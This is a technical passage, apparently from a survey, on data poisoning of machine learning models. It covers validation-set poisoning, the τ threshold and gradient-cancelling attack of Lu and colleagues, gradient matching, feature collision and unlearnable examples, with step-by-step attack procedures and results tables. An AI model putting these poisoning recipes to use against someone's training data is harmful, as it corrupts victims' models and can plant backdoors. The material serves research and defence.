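Poisoned validation samples can directly influence which model a victim keeps. Suppose a victim saves a model after epoch 10 that is 92% accurate on clean data, and another after epoch 30 that is 91% accurate but has learned a backdoor. The validation set has 980 clean samples and 20 that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. The earlier model matches none of the attacker's 20 labels and scores 90.2%, while the later one matches all of them and scores 91.2%. The victim keeps the backdoored model, although no one has computed a gradient on those 20 samples. Poisoned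 validation data can only help the victim choose a backdoored model that training has already produced.

### Losses that couple samples

In the usual classification loss, each sample contributes a separate term. Contrastive losses instead compare samples with one another. A common one for images and captions gives each image i a similarity score sᵢⱼ with every caption j in the batch, and the loss on the image is

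−log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σ exp(sᵢⱼ)), summing over all captions j in the batch

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct caption's score is this probability minus one. If the probability is 0.98, the derivative is −0.02, so the image hardly affects the parameters through that score. If a poison in the batch has a caption that scores just as highly for this image, the probability of the correct caption falls to about 0.495 and the derivative becomes −0.505. This is about 25 times as large, although the attacker hasn't altered the clean image or its caption.

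The replay reproduces the trained parameters in this case, so gradients remain the only route. But a poison's influence is no longer limited to its own term in the loss, and removing the poison would also change the clean images' gradients. The remainder in *TraceGuard*'s formula covers such interactions, among other things. Mixup augmentation, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also couples samples because it can blend a poison with a clean image.

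### Learners without gradient steps

Poisoned data can also affect learners that compute no gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored samples closest to it. With k = 5, an attacker who places three samples with the desired label closer to the target than any clean sample determines the predicted label. No parameters change, because the stored data are the model. If the classifier compares features from a neural network, poisons can act both by changing the network's gradients and by being in the stored set.

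A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the victim picks each question by how well it separates the labels. Suppose the best first question leads to 10 errors on the training data and the runner-up to 11. Adding two poisons that only the runner-up classifies correctly raises the first question's errors to 12, so the runner-up replaces it and every later question may change too. Most small changes to a poison have no effect on the tree, but a few change it abruptly. The attack method of Muñoz-González and colleagues requires parameters that change smoothly during training, so an attacker can't apply it directly to such a tree. With gradient-boosted trees, the victim computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each prediction, but still searches for questions that fit those gradients.

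Ordinary linear regression doesn't need gradient steps, because a formula gives the best parameters directly. But the sample gradients add up to zero at that solution, so gradients still describe which models an attacker can produce, even if the victim never computes one. The Bayesian linear regression that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use in their defence against poisoning also estimates the amount of noise from the training data. Poisoned samples that are inconsistent with the clean ones can raise this estimate, which makes the model's predictions less certain.

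### The claim in a defensible form

The argument holds for a narrower class of victims. Suppose the victim fixes the preparation of the data, the hyperparameters and the order of the samples in advance, and the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each sample. Suppose also that the model stores no statistics of the data. Each update then has the form

θₜ = Uₜ(θₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁, the gradients at θₜ₋₁ of the samples in batch t)

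where mₜ₋₁ is whatever the optimiser remembers from earlier gradients, and the rule Uₜ doesn't depend on the data. Momentum, Adam, weight decay and gradient clipping all fit this form. Fixing the order matters because adding samples can change how many steps an epoch has and which clean samples share a batch.

Under these conditions, two datasets produce the same model if training starts from the same parameters and the sample gradients match at every step, however different the samples look. A poisoned sample directly changes only its own gradient. It affects the gradients of clean samples only later, through the parameters its gradient has moved.

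## Which gradients and which final models poisoned data can produce

A data poisoner has to find samples that produce the gradients they want, and for some gradients no such samples exist. This limits the directions in which poisoned samples can push the model at each step and the final models that training can produce.

### Gradients that permitted data can produce

At fixed parameters, each sample the attacker may submit has a gradient, and a set of poisons contributes the average of its samples' gradients. The achievable gradients are all the averages that permitted data can produce. If two samples have gradients a and b, the attacker can get close to any point on the line segment between a and b by choosing how many copies of each to submit. With enough poisons, the attacker can similarly get close to any weighted average of the individual sample gradients.

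The earlier logistic regression example, with w = (1, 0) and clean samples at (2, 0), shows how limits on the data shrink this set.

| What the attacker may submit | First entry of the gradient | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Any point with either label | −0.28 or more | any value |
| Features between −2 and 2, either label | −0.28 to 1.76 | −1.76 to 1.76 |
| Clean samples with each feature changed by at most 0.1, true label | −0.247 to −0.229 | −0.013 to 0.013 |

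The poison in that example had the gradient (0, 1). An attacker who can only make small changes to clean samples can get the second entry to at most 0.013, so they would need about 77 times as many poisons to have the same effect on that entry. A perturbation bound usually restricts an attacker less on images, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a network's features.

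The size of the input also limits which gradients poisoned data can produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. ResNet-18, an image network common in poisoning experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and its gradient has one entry for each. Small changes to one image can move that image's gradient in at most 3,072 independent directions. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) presents this as a hint that data are less expressive than gradients an attacker sends directly, and notes that there may be no poisons that exactly reproduce a chosen gradient.

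Counting dimensions gives only a rough idea of which gradients poisoned data can produce. About 3,600 images may not be able to produce every gradient of ResNet-18, even though they contain as many numbers as the model has parameters. In the logistic example, a sample has two features and the model has two parameters, yet no data can bring the gradient's first entry below −0.28. An attack may still succeed when the data has too few dimensions to produce every gradient, because many different gradients may serve the attacker equally well.

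### Where the poison gradient can cancel the clean one

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, leave aside the path of training and ask where it can come to rest. Gradient descent stops moving the parameters when the full training gradient is zero. They therefore count a model w as reachable if some permitted set of poisons satisfies

g_clean(w) + ε_d · g_poison(w) = 0

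where ε_d is the poison ratio. Both gradients are taken at the model the attacker wants, whatever parameters the victim starts from. The poison gradient must point exactly opposite to the clean gradient and be 1/ε_d times as long. At a poison ratio of 3%, that means 33 times as long.

Adding poisons makes the condition easier to meet because each one has to contribute less. If the attacker controls the entire training set, there is no clean gradient, and the poisons' gradients only have to cancel one another. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) studied a similar problem, in which a helpful teacher builds the entire training set and tries to teach a chosen model with as few examples as possible. If an attacker who controls the entire training set can't produce a given model, no poison ratio will make that model reachable.

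A zero gradient at w does not guarantee that the victim will end up there. Training may move away from w after any small disturbance, or the victim may start closer to another point where the gradient is zero. Conversely, a victim who stops early can end up with a model that isn't reachable in this sense. In the earlier logistic example, the full gradient is never exactly zero, but the poisons still change the model at every step.

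### Squared loss allows every model

In linear regression with the squared loss, a sample's gradient is (w · x − y) · x. An attacker who wants the gradient v can submit x = v with y = w · v − 1. The term in parentheses then equals 1, so the gradient is v. If features and labels are unbounded, copies of a single sample can therefore produce any gradient, and the attacker can reach any model at any poison ratio above zero. Lu and colleagues note that this remains true if the victim adds a penalty on large parameters.

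For example, suppose the model is θx and every clean sample has x = 1 and y = 3, so clean training gives θ = 3. The attacker wants θ = 0, where each clean sample has gradient −3. With one poison per hundred clean samples, the poison's gradient has to be 300, so the attacker can use x = 1 and y = −300. With one poison per thousand, the same x requires y = −3,000.

The poison ratio matters again when the data values are limited. If x must be 1 and y must lie between −3 and 3, the largest poison gradient at θ = 0 is 3, and the attacker needs as many poisons as clean samples. If x may be as large as 10, the poison gradient can reach 30, and one poison per ten clean samples is enough.

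Statisticians have long known that one bad point can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Lu and colleagues showed that the attacker can also choose where the fit ends up. In their test on two-dimensional data, the attack reached its target at every poison ratio they tried, but at lower ratios the poisoned points lay further from the clean data.

### Logistic loss sets a threshold

For logistic regression, let m = y(w · x). This number, called the margin, is positive when the model w classifies the sample correctly, and grows with the model's confidence. The inner product of w with the sample's gradient is

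⟨w, g_sample⟩ = −m / (1 + exp(m))

Suppose the clean gradient has a positive inner product with w, so that gradient descent on the clean data would shrink the model along w. To hold the model in place, the poisons need gradients with a negative inner product, which requires samples that w classifies correctly. A larger margin makes the inner product more negative at first, but it also makes the model more confident, which soon shrinks the gradient. The inner product is lowest, at about −0.28, when the margin is about 1.28 and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.22. No sample gives a lower value, however extreme its features, and neither does any average of samples.

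Taking the inner product of w with both sides of the cancellation condition gives ⟨w, g_clean⟩ = −ε_d · ⟨w, g_poison⟩. The right-hand side can be at most 0.28 · ε_d. The model is therefore unreachable if the poison ratio is below

τ = max(⟨w, g_clean⟩, 0) / 0.28

If the inner product of w with the clean gradient is 0.05, then τ is about 0.18, and the attacker needs about 18 poisons per 100 clean samples, or about 15% of the combined training set.

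When features are unbounded, a poison ratio of τ is also enough. The attacker labels every poisoned point +1 and places it in the direction of the clean gradient, at the distance where its margin is 1.28. The gradient from the poisoned points is then exactly opposite to the clean one and just large enough to cancel it. If τ is zero, any positive poison ratio is enough.

Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean samples on a line, two positive at −1 and 1 and one negative at 0. Logistic regression with a constant term gives every point a 2/3 probability of being positive. The attacker wants a model with parameters twice as large, which raises the probability to 4/5. The formula gives τ ≈ 0.66, or about two poisons for the three clean samples. Adding two positive samples at 0 produces this model, because the training set then has four positives and one negative.

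The value 0.28 is specific to the logistic loss. Lu and colleagues also construct a loss that is zero for every correctly classified sample, so poisons that w classifies correctly have zero gradient. A model that misclassifies even one clean sample is then unreachable at any poison ratio. They add that this may not be a sensible loss to train with.

### The threshold limits confidence more than accuracy

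The inner product of w with the clean gradient is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the parameters grow in the same proportion. It is large for a model that is confidently wrong about the clean data. Halving every parameter of a two-class linear model makes it less confident without changing its predictions, and τ shrinks towards zero as the parameters do.

If feature values are unbounded, an attacker who accepts a low-confidence model can produce any pattern of mistakes that a linear classifier can make, using as few poisons as they like. The fewer the poisons, the further they must lie from the clean data. For a model with very small parameters, the construction places each poison at a distance of about 2/ε_d times the length of the clean gradient, where ε_d is the poison ratio. At a ratio of 0.1%, the distance is about 2,000 times that length, which a limit on pixel values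 would usually rule out.

### More classes and deeper networks

With more than two classes, the poisons can have a more negative inner product with the model's parameters, as low as about −1.10 for 10 classes and −3.15 for 200. The proven threshold is therefore about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives for 10 classes, and about an eleventh for 200. In these cases, Lu and colleagues prove that the poison ratio must be at least this high, but not that this is enough. They still use the two-class formula in their main experiments because they find it predicts the results better. The τ values they report for ten-class problems are thus estimates, and the true minimum could be lower.

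One of their own tests suggests that it is. They calculated τ = 2.33 for a ten-class logistic regression model that an earlier attack had produced with as many poisoned samples as clean ones. If τ were a strict minimum and training had fully converged, no attack could have produced that model at a poison ratio of 1. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is below 1 and therefore consistent with the result.

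In a neural network, the threshold applies to the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the features from the earlier layers. This is only a necessary condition, for several reasons:

- The same poisons must also cancel the clean gradient in every earlier layer.
- The features that cancel the last layer's gradient may not be ones that any permitted image can produce.
- Even if w is a resting point, training may lead to another one.

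The last layer also sets a minimum number of distinct poisons. One sample's gradient in that layer is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. If the clean gradient has rank s, the attacker needs at least s different poisons to cancel it. In a ten-class network s is at most 9, so this restriction is weak in practice.

### Other models can do the same harm

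An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier usually doesn't care which bad model the victim ends up with. A value of τ rules out only one of these models. To prove the victim safe from a given loss of accuracy, a defender would have to rule out every model that loses at least that much.

Clean data counteracts a backdoor attack much less, because the backdoored model classifies ordinary samples correctly. The clean gradient at that model is therefore small, and the poisons have little to cancel. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), poisoning 1% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, left the accuracy of a single trained quadratic neuron at 97%. Even with the weakest trigger tested, the attack succeeded on 97% of the images that carried it. A linear model trained on the same data gave the attacker's answer on only 15% of such images, although a trigger five times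 as strong raised this to 59%. A high threshold for producing a model that misclassifies most digits would not have prevented this attack.

### From the KKT attack to gradient cancelling

Attackers can also use the cancellation condition to construct poisons, as in the KKT attack, which is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker first chooses a target model, then looks for poisons that make the full gradient zero at that model. Because the target is fixed, the attacker no longer has to solve two nested problems. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that attackers can obtain a target quickly by training a model on data with flipped labels, but that the attack can be no better than the target.

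The KKT attack may also use more poisons than it needs. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) calculated lower bounds on the number of poisons needed to produce the same models as the KKT attack. On two image datasets, the attack used far more than the bound. Either the attack is inefficient, as the paper concludes, or the bound is too low.

Lu and colleagues refined the KKT attack into one they call gradient cancelling, which also works on neural networks. It proceeds as follows:

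1. Choose a target model w and compute the clean gradient there once.
2. Copy a random selection of clean samples to serve as the initial poisons.
3. Compute the poison gradient at w and the remainder r = g_clean + ε_d · g_poison.
4. Adjust every pixel of every poison in the direction that reduces ½‖r‖², leaving the labels alone.
5. If the attack has to respect limits on pixel values, move any value outside them back to the nearest permitted one.
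6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until r stops shrinking. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds.

The derivative in step 4 shows how the sample gradient changes as a pixel changes. Automatic differentiation can compute the product of this derivative with r using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The loop involves no training. Gradient matching, a related attack, aligns only the direction of the gradients, whereas gradient cancelling also has to get their length right.

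When the attacker adjusts the pixels of a fixed number of images, minimising ‖r‖² is generally not a convex problem, so the search can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. A large remainder may therefore mean that the search failed, even though suitable poisons exist. The problem would be convex if the attacker could choose any mixture of all possible samples.

Lu and colleagues found harmful targets by editing a trained model's weights directly with GradPC, an existing method that moves the weights along a gradient within a set limit. Larger changes generally do more damage but also raise τ. To choose among targets, they recommend discarding those with τ above the attacker's poison ratio, running gradient cancelling on the rest, and keeping the one that reduces validation accuracy the most.

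### How well gradient cancelling works

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained each victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and the "direct edit" column gives the drop for the target model itself.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Direct edit | τ | ε_d = 3% | ε_d = 10% | ε_d = 100% | ε_d = τ |
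|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.0% | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

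At ε_d = 100%, the victim trains on as many poisoned samples as clean ones. At ε_d = 3%, gradient cancelling did much more damage than TGDA, an earlier attack from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 points, and gradient matching, adapted to this goal, lowered it by 6.0.

Lu and colleagues describe τ as a transition above which, and only above which, attacks become effective. The evidence supports this for exact targets in two-class problems. They made a dataset of 200 points on which logistic regression was perfectly accurate, and chose targets that got every point wrong. The attack reduced accuracy to zero only when the poison ratio was at least τ. In the example with three points, they tried a ratio of 0.52 against the target with τ ≈ 0.66, and the remainder stayed above zero at every learning rate. Dividing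 the target's parameters by 1.1 lowered τ to about 0.51, and the same attack then succeeded at once.

The ten-class results show no such transition in accuracy. A poison ratio of 10% lowered the logistic regression model's accuracy by 63.8 points, nine-tenths of the target's full effect, although τ was 1.15 and even the lower, ten-class threshold is about 0.29. The victim evidently ended up with a different model that was almost as bad. Halving the target's parameters, which left its accuracy the same, raised the accuracy loss at a 3% ratio from 23 to 44 points. At a 100% ratio, the retrained model was even less accurate than its target. A defender who took τ as the amount of poison needed to do serious harm would badly overestimate that amount.

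The MNIST figures in the table come from poisons whose pixel values could lie outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the pixels to that range, the losses at a 3% ratio fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the fully connected network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. At a 100% ratio, close to its calculated τ of 1.15, logistic regression lost 29 points, compared with 67 without the restriction. The formula for τ doesn't include this restriction, which ruled out much of the original attack.

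The attacker in these experiments also knew the architecture and the clean training data. Letting the attacker replace randomly chosen clean samples instead of adding to the dataset made little difference, and at a 3% ratio on MNIST it increased the losses by at most 0.25 points.

### Changing weights directly

An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly doesn't have to overcome the gradient from clean data, unlike one who poisons the training data. To compare the two attacks, Lu and colleagues measured how far each moved the weights relative to the length of the original weight vector. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points.

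| Model | TGDA poisons, ε_d = 3% | Relative movement under TGDA | Direct edit, movement limited to 0.5 | Direct edit, movement limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 2.45 | 22.6 | 70.9 |
| Fully connected network | 1.5 | 0.55 | 20.0 | 66.9 |
| Convolutional network | 1.1 | 0.74 | 24.8 | 86.2 |

The poisons moved the convolutional network's weights by almost three-quarters of their length, but its accuracy fell by only about one point. Random changes a tenth of that length lowered its accuracy by 27 points. The direction of the movement evidently matters much more than its length. Unlike a direct edit to the weights, the victim's gradient descent on mostly clean data keeps correcting changes that raise the clean loss, so large movements mostly leave the clean predictions intact.

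The comparison understates what an attacker with access to the weights could do, because the direct edits are not the most damaging ones possible. When the limit was 0.1, GradPC's edit lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, far less than random changes of that size did.

Gradient cancelling closes part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, its poisons lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points at a ratio of 3%, compared with 21.7 points for the direct edit that the attack aimed to reproduce. At a ratio of τ the drop reached 20.0 points, but this required the attacker to supply more than half of the training set. For the fully connected network on MNIST, coming within a point of the 20-point drop from a direct edit took almost two and a half poisoned samples per clean sample.

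### Later evidence

Later papers have tested the attack more than they have tested the threshold. The doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) presents τ as the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to achieve given parameters. It also extends gradient cancelling to victims who use a pretrained network to extract features. The attacker can work out which features the poisons should have, then look for images that produce them. This directly addresses a gap in the threshold for neural networks, since a poisoner can't use a set of features without finding images that match it.

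*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) studies backdoors in a classifier built on linear regression. Its theory predicts that attack success rises steeply as the poisoned fraction increases from zero, then levels off. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet with a small square as the trigger. These results are consistent with the finding that the squared loss has no minimum poison ratio, though they don't test τ.

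The evidence on gradient cancelling is mixed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point with 2.5% of the training data corrupted, while Lu and colleagues found a drop of 13.7 points at a 3% ratio. The paper's own attack brought accuracy down to 78% with the same 2.5% corrupted. That attack adjusts the poisons to raise the trained model's loss and doesn't aim at any particular set of parameters, so a threshold calculated for one set of parameters is of little use in predicting how much the attack can lower accuracy.

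## Aligning poisoned gradients with the attacker's objective

Gradient cancelling targets one complete set of parameters, but the owner of the suspicious bag can accept any parameters that make the scanner pass the bag. A picture of the bag labelled "safe" would have a sample gradient equal to the gradient of the attacker's loss, whatever parameters the victim had reached. The human observer would reject that picture, so the owner needs permitted pictures that produce a similar gradient.

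### Gradient matching

The attack that Geiping and colleagues designed starts with P training images that already have the label the attacker wants. For the luggage scanner, these are pictures of harmless bags. The attacker looks for small changes Δᵢ that make the average gradient of these images imitate the gradient of the mislabelled target. Ideally,

(1/P) Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ) ≈ ∇L(f(x_target, θ), y_attacker)

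would hold at every θ the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the lengths of gradients vary so much over a training run. They match only the directions, by minimising

B = 1 − ⟨g_attacker, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_attacker‖ · ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the gradient alignment. B is therefore 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

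Because B ignores gradient length, a set of poisons with a tiny but perfectly aligned gradient would have B = 0 and would hardly change the model. Matching only direction still worked better on networks of ordinary size. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16, it succeeded against 91% of ResNet-18 victims, compared with 61% for matching the full gradients by squared distance. Squared distance did better only on very narrow versions of the network, with a base width of fewer than 16 channels instead of the usual 64.

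The poisons' gradients only have to match the attacker's gradient on average. For example, if the attacker's gradient is (1, 0), the poison gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are each 45 degrees away from it, but their average is (1, 0).

The search proceeds as follows:

1. Train a clean network or download one, and keep its parameters θ fixed from then on.
2. Compute g_attacker at θ from the target image and the attacker's label.
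3. Pick P training images with that label and give each a random change within the bound ε.
4. Randomly shift, crop and sometimes mirror the changed images, then compute their average gradient and B.
5. Differentiate B with respect to every pixel and adjust the pixels to reduce it. Move any change larger than ε back to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the search has made 250 adjustments.
7. Run the search from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

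The attacker never simulates the victim's training but still has to run a long enough search. The success rate fell to 40% when the search used 50 adjustments instead of 250.

If the attacker could change a single poison image without limit, the best choice would be the target image itself. Geiping and colleagues point out that the search then amounts to reconstructing an image from its gradient, which earlier work on federated learning had shown was possible. The perturbation bound keeps the poison from becoming the target image, which an observer would reject.

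### What the descent proposition assumes

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result on gradient descent to explain why a victim who minimises the training loss should also lower the attacker's. Their proposition has five premises:

- The attacker's loss cannot fall below some fixed value. The usual classification loss is never negative, so this holds.
- The gradient of the attacker's loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. Many networks contain units whose slope jumps at zero, so for them this is an approximation.
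- The victim uses plain gradient descent on the whole training set. Real victims use random batches and often momentum.
- Each step is short enough to satisfy the learning-rate condition given earlier, which requires the full training gradient to point partly in the attacker's direction.
- From some step onwards, the cosine between the full training gradient and the attacker's gradient stays above a fixed positive number.

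With the corrected learning-rate condition, the first four premises guarantee that the attacker's loss falls at every step. Adding the fifth does not guarantee that the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero and the victim ends up at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, although it is meant to.

Suppose the model has one parameter, the training loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 2)². A victim who starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The two losses' gradients point the same way at every step, so their cosine is always 1. But the attacker's loss only falls from 2 towards 0.5, because the victim converges to the minimum of the training loss at θ = 1, where the gradient of the attacker's loss still has length 1.

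The proof adds up the decreases in the attacker's objective as though every step were about as long as the condition allows. But the steps get shorter as the training gradient shrinks, so the decreases shrink too. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that either the attacker's gradient becomes arbitrarily small at some steps, or the victim's parameters move a finite total distance. This may still be enough for the attacker, since the bag passes as soon as "safe" becomes the most probable label.

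### Alignment during actual training

The fifth premise is the most demanding, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker aligns the poison gradient at one fixed θ, but the proposition requires the full gradient, including clean samples, to be aligned at parameters the attacker has never computed.

Geiping and colleagues measured cosines that stayed positive in the poisoned run and turned negative in the clean one, which supports a looser version of the premise. Each value is an average over all the batches in an epoch, and many of those batches contained one poison or none, so a positive average doesn't show that every step helped the attacker. The average also gives every batch the same weight, although a batch with a longer gradient moves the model further. Geiping and colleagues argue that the sign of the alignment matters more than its size, but a cosine could stay positive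 while falling toward zero, which would violate the premise. The victims' misclassification of the target is better evidence that enough alignment survives.

Most of the poisons in an attack may contribute little. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched combinations of 500 poisons for the smallest subset that made an attack succeed by itself. When the victim trained from scratch on poisons from gradient matching, 8% of them, about 40 images, were enough. When the victim trained only a final layer on fixed features, about 90% were needed. Yang and colleagues suggest that small pixel changes can bring only a few images close to a gradient with millions of entries, and that the gradient of one layer is much easier to match. During training, the gradients of the effective poisons became more similar to the target's gradient and less similar to one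 another.

### The gradient of the last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of features h, which the earlier layers have computed from the image. It multiplies them by a matrix W with one row per class, which gives a score z_k for each class k. The network converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). For a sample with label y, the usual loss is −log p_y, or

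L = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

The derivative of L with respect to z_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the label. Raising the weight W_kj by a small amount raises z_k by that amount times h_j. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂W_kj = (p_k − y_k) · h_j

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the last layer is the prediction minus the label, times the features.

Suppose the scanner gives the attacker's bag a 99% probability of being unsafe. If the victim trained on a picture of that bag labelled "safe", the prediction minus the label would be 0.99 for "unsafe" and −0.99 for "safe". One step would raise the bag's "safe" score by 0.99 · η · ‖h‖² and lower its "unsafe" score by the same amount. For an ordinary safe bag that the scanner recognises with 99% confidence, the prediction differs from the label by only 0.01 for each class. If the ordinary bag's feature vector is as long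 as the attacker's bag's, its gradient is 1/99 as long and points along the ordinary bag's own features.

### Feature collision

An attacker can therefore get the gradient of the mislabelled target by giving a harmless bag the target's features. In the attack of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the poison is the image x that minimises

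‖h(x) − h(target)‖² + β · ‖x − base‖²

The base is an ordinary image with the attacker's label. In this method, called feature collision, the first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base's. β sets the balance between the two terms.

If the features are fixed and the collision is exact, the poison and the target give the last layer identical inputs. The poison's gradient then matches the attacker's gradient in direction and length at every W the victim passes through. The victim also can't fit the poison's label without giving the target the same label.

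Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that separated photographs of dogs from those of fish, with 900 training images of each. They kept the features of a pretrained network fixed and retrained only the last layer. In each of 1,099 trials they added a single poison aimed at a different test image, and every trial succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The poison rotated the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch.

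The perfect score was partly due to the task. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally attainable. In *SAGE*'s tests, feature collision with fixed features succeeded in only 15–35% of trials on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) places the features of several poisons around the target's, so that the target lies near the centre. The formula for the last layer suggests why this helps. If the poisons' predictions are similar, their average gradient is roughly (prediction minus label) times their average features. Each poison's features can then differ from the target's, as long as their average is close to it. In the *SAGE* tests, this attack succeeded in 95–100% of trials with fixed features.

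### When the victim retrains the features

If the victim also trains the earlier layers, their parameters have gradients too. For these parameters, written θ_early, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ_early = (∂h/∂θ_early)ᵀ · Wᵀ · (p − y)

A poison that collides with the target has the same W, p and y as the target. But ∂h/∂θ_early depends on everything the earlier layers compute from the image, and the poison's pixels still look like the base, so the two gradients differ, usually from the first step. The victim can also fit the poison by changing how the early layers process it until its features look like those of its own class again, and the target's features need not change with them.

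Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they gave a picture of a frog nearly the same features as a picture of an aeroplane in a small pretrained CIFAR-10 network, then retrained every layer. The decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed, which moved the poison's features back near those of other frogs. To poison such a network, they had to use about 50 poison images and blend a faint copy of the target into each. The attack then succeeded up to 60% of the time.

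Gradient matching includes the gradients of all layers in B, so it also searches for pixel changes that push the early layers in the attacker's direction. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the objectives on victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. They optimized the two feature-based objectives with their own search procedure, but used the original code for MetaPoison, which simulates a few steps of the victim's training.

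| Attack | ResNet-18, ε = 16 | Six-layer network, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 1.25% | 52.5% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% (at ε = 16) |

Each figure covers ten targets and eight victims per target, so the Poison Frogs objective fooled one of 80 ResNet-18 victims. The feature-based objectives worked far better on the shallower network, although the larger perturbation bound there also made the task easier. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair, because its designers had tuned it for a smaller bound combined with colour changes.

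Attacking several targets at once is harder because the poisons' gradients have to match a combination of gradients from unrelated images. With 1% of the training data poisoned in each case, the success rate per target on ResNet-18 fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

### ImageNet

Because the search uses one set of parameters and only the poisoned images, an attacker can poison ImageNet with a downloaded network. Geiping and colleagues needed less than four hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days. With 0.05% of the training data poisoned and ε = 8, the attack succeeded against eight of ten ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, each with a different target.

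A 0.05% share of ImageNet's training images is about 640 images, all with the attacker's label. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the attacker must control about half the images in an average class. On CIFAR-10, a 1% share of the training images is a tenth of one class.

The attacker doesn't need the victim to collect every poison. In another ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's training data, poisons included, and all five attacks still succeeded. When they removed 70%, three of the five succeeded.

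### Lowering accuracy and leaving nothing to learn

An attacker who wants to ruin the whole model can use the same method by setting g_attacker to the gradient of a loss that falls as the model gets worse. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss gives a gradient exactly opposite to the clean one, but samples the model already gets wrong dominate it, because the prediction minus the label is close to zero for the rest. The loss −log(1 − p_y) lets the attacker concentrate on predictions that are still right, because its derivative with respect to the correct label's score is p_y, which is largest for the samples the model most confidently classifies correctly.

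Matching only the gradient's direction may not be enough for this goal, because the poisons have to overcome the clean gradient on the entire task. This may be why gradient matching did much less damage than gradient cancelling in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

Other attacks aim for almost no gradient at all. People who publish pictures and don't want others to train on them can add noise that makes each picture's label very easy to predict, which produces what researchers call unlearnable examples. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, use a small visible sticker for the same purpose. They adjust the stickers and the parameters of a surrogate model in turn, both to lower the training loss:

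minimise Σ L(f(xᵢ + stickerᵢ, θ), yᵢ) over the stickers and θ

A victim who trains on these pictures quickly learns to predict the labels from the stickers. The prediction minus the label then approaches zero, and so does the gradient of the last layer, whatever else the picture contains. Little gradient remains to train the model to recognise the objects, and test images have no stickers for it to rely on. Zhang and colleagues put a sticker on every training image. If many images had none, the gradients from those images would still train the model to recognise the objects.

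### Victims who train adversarially

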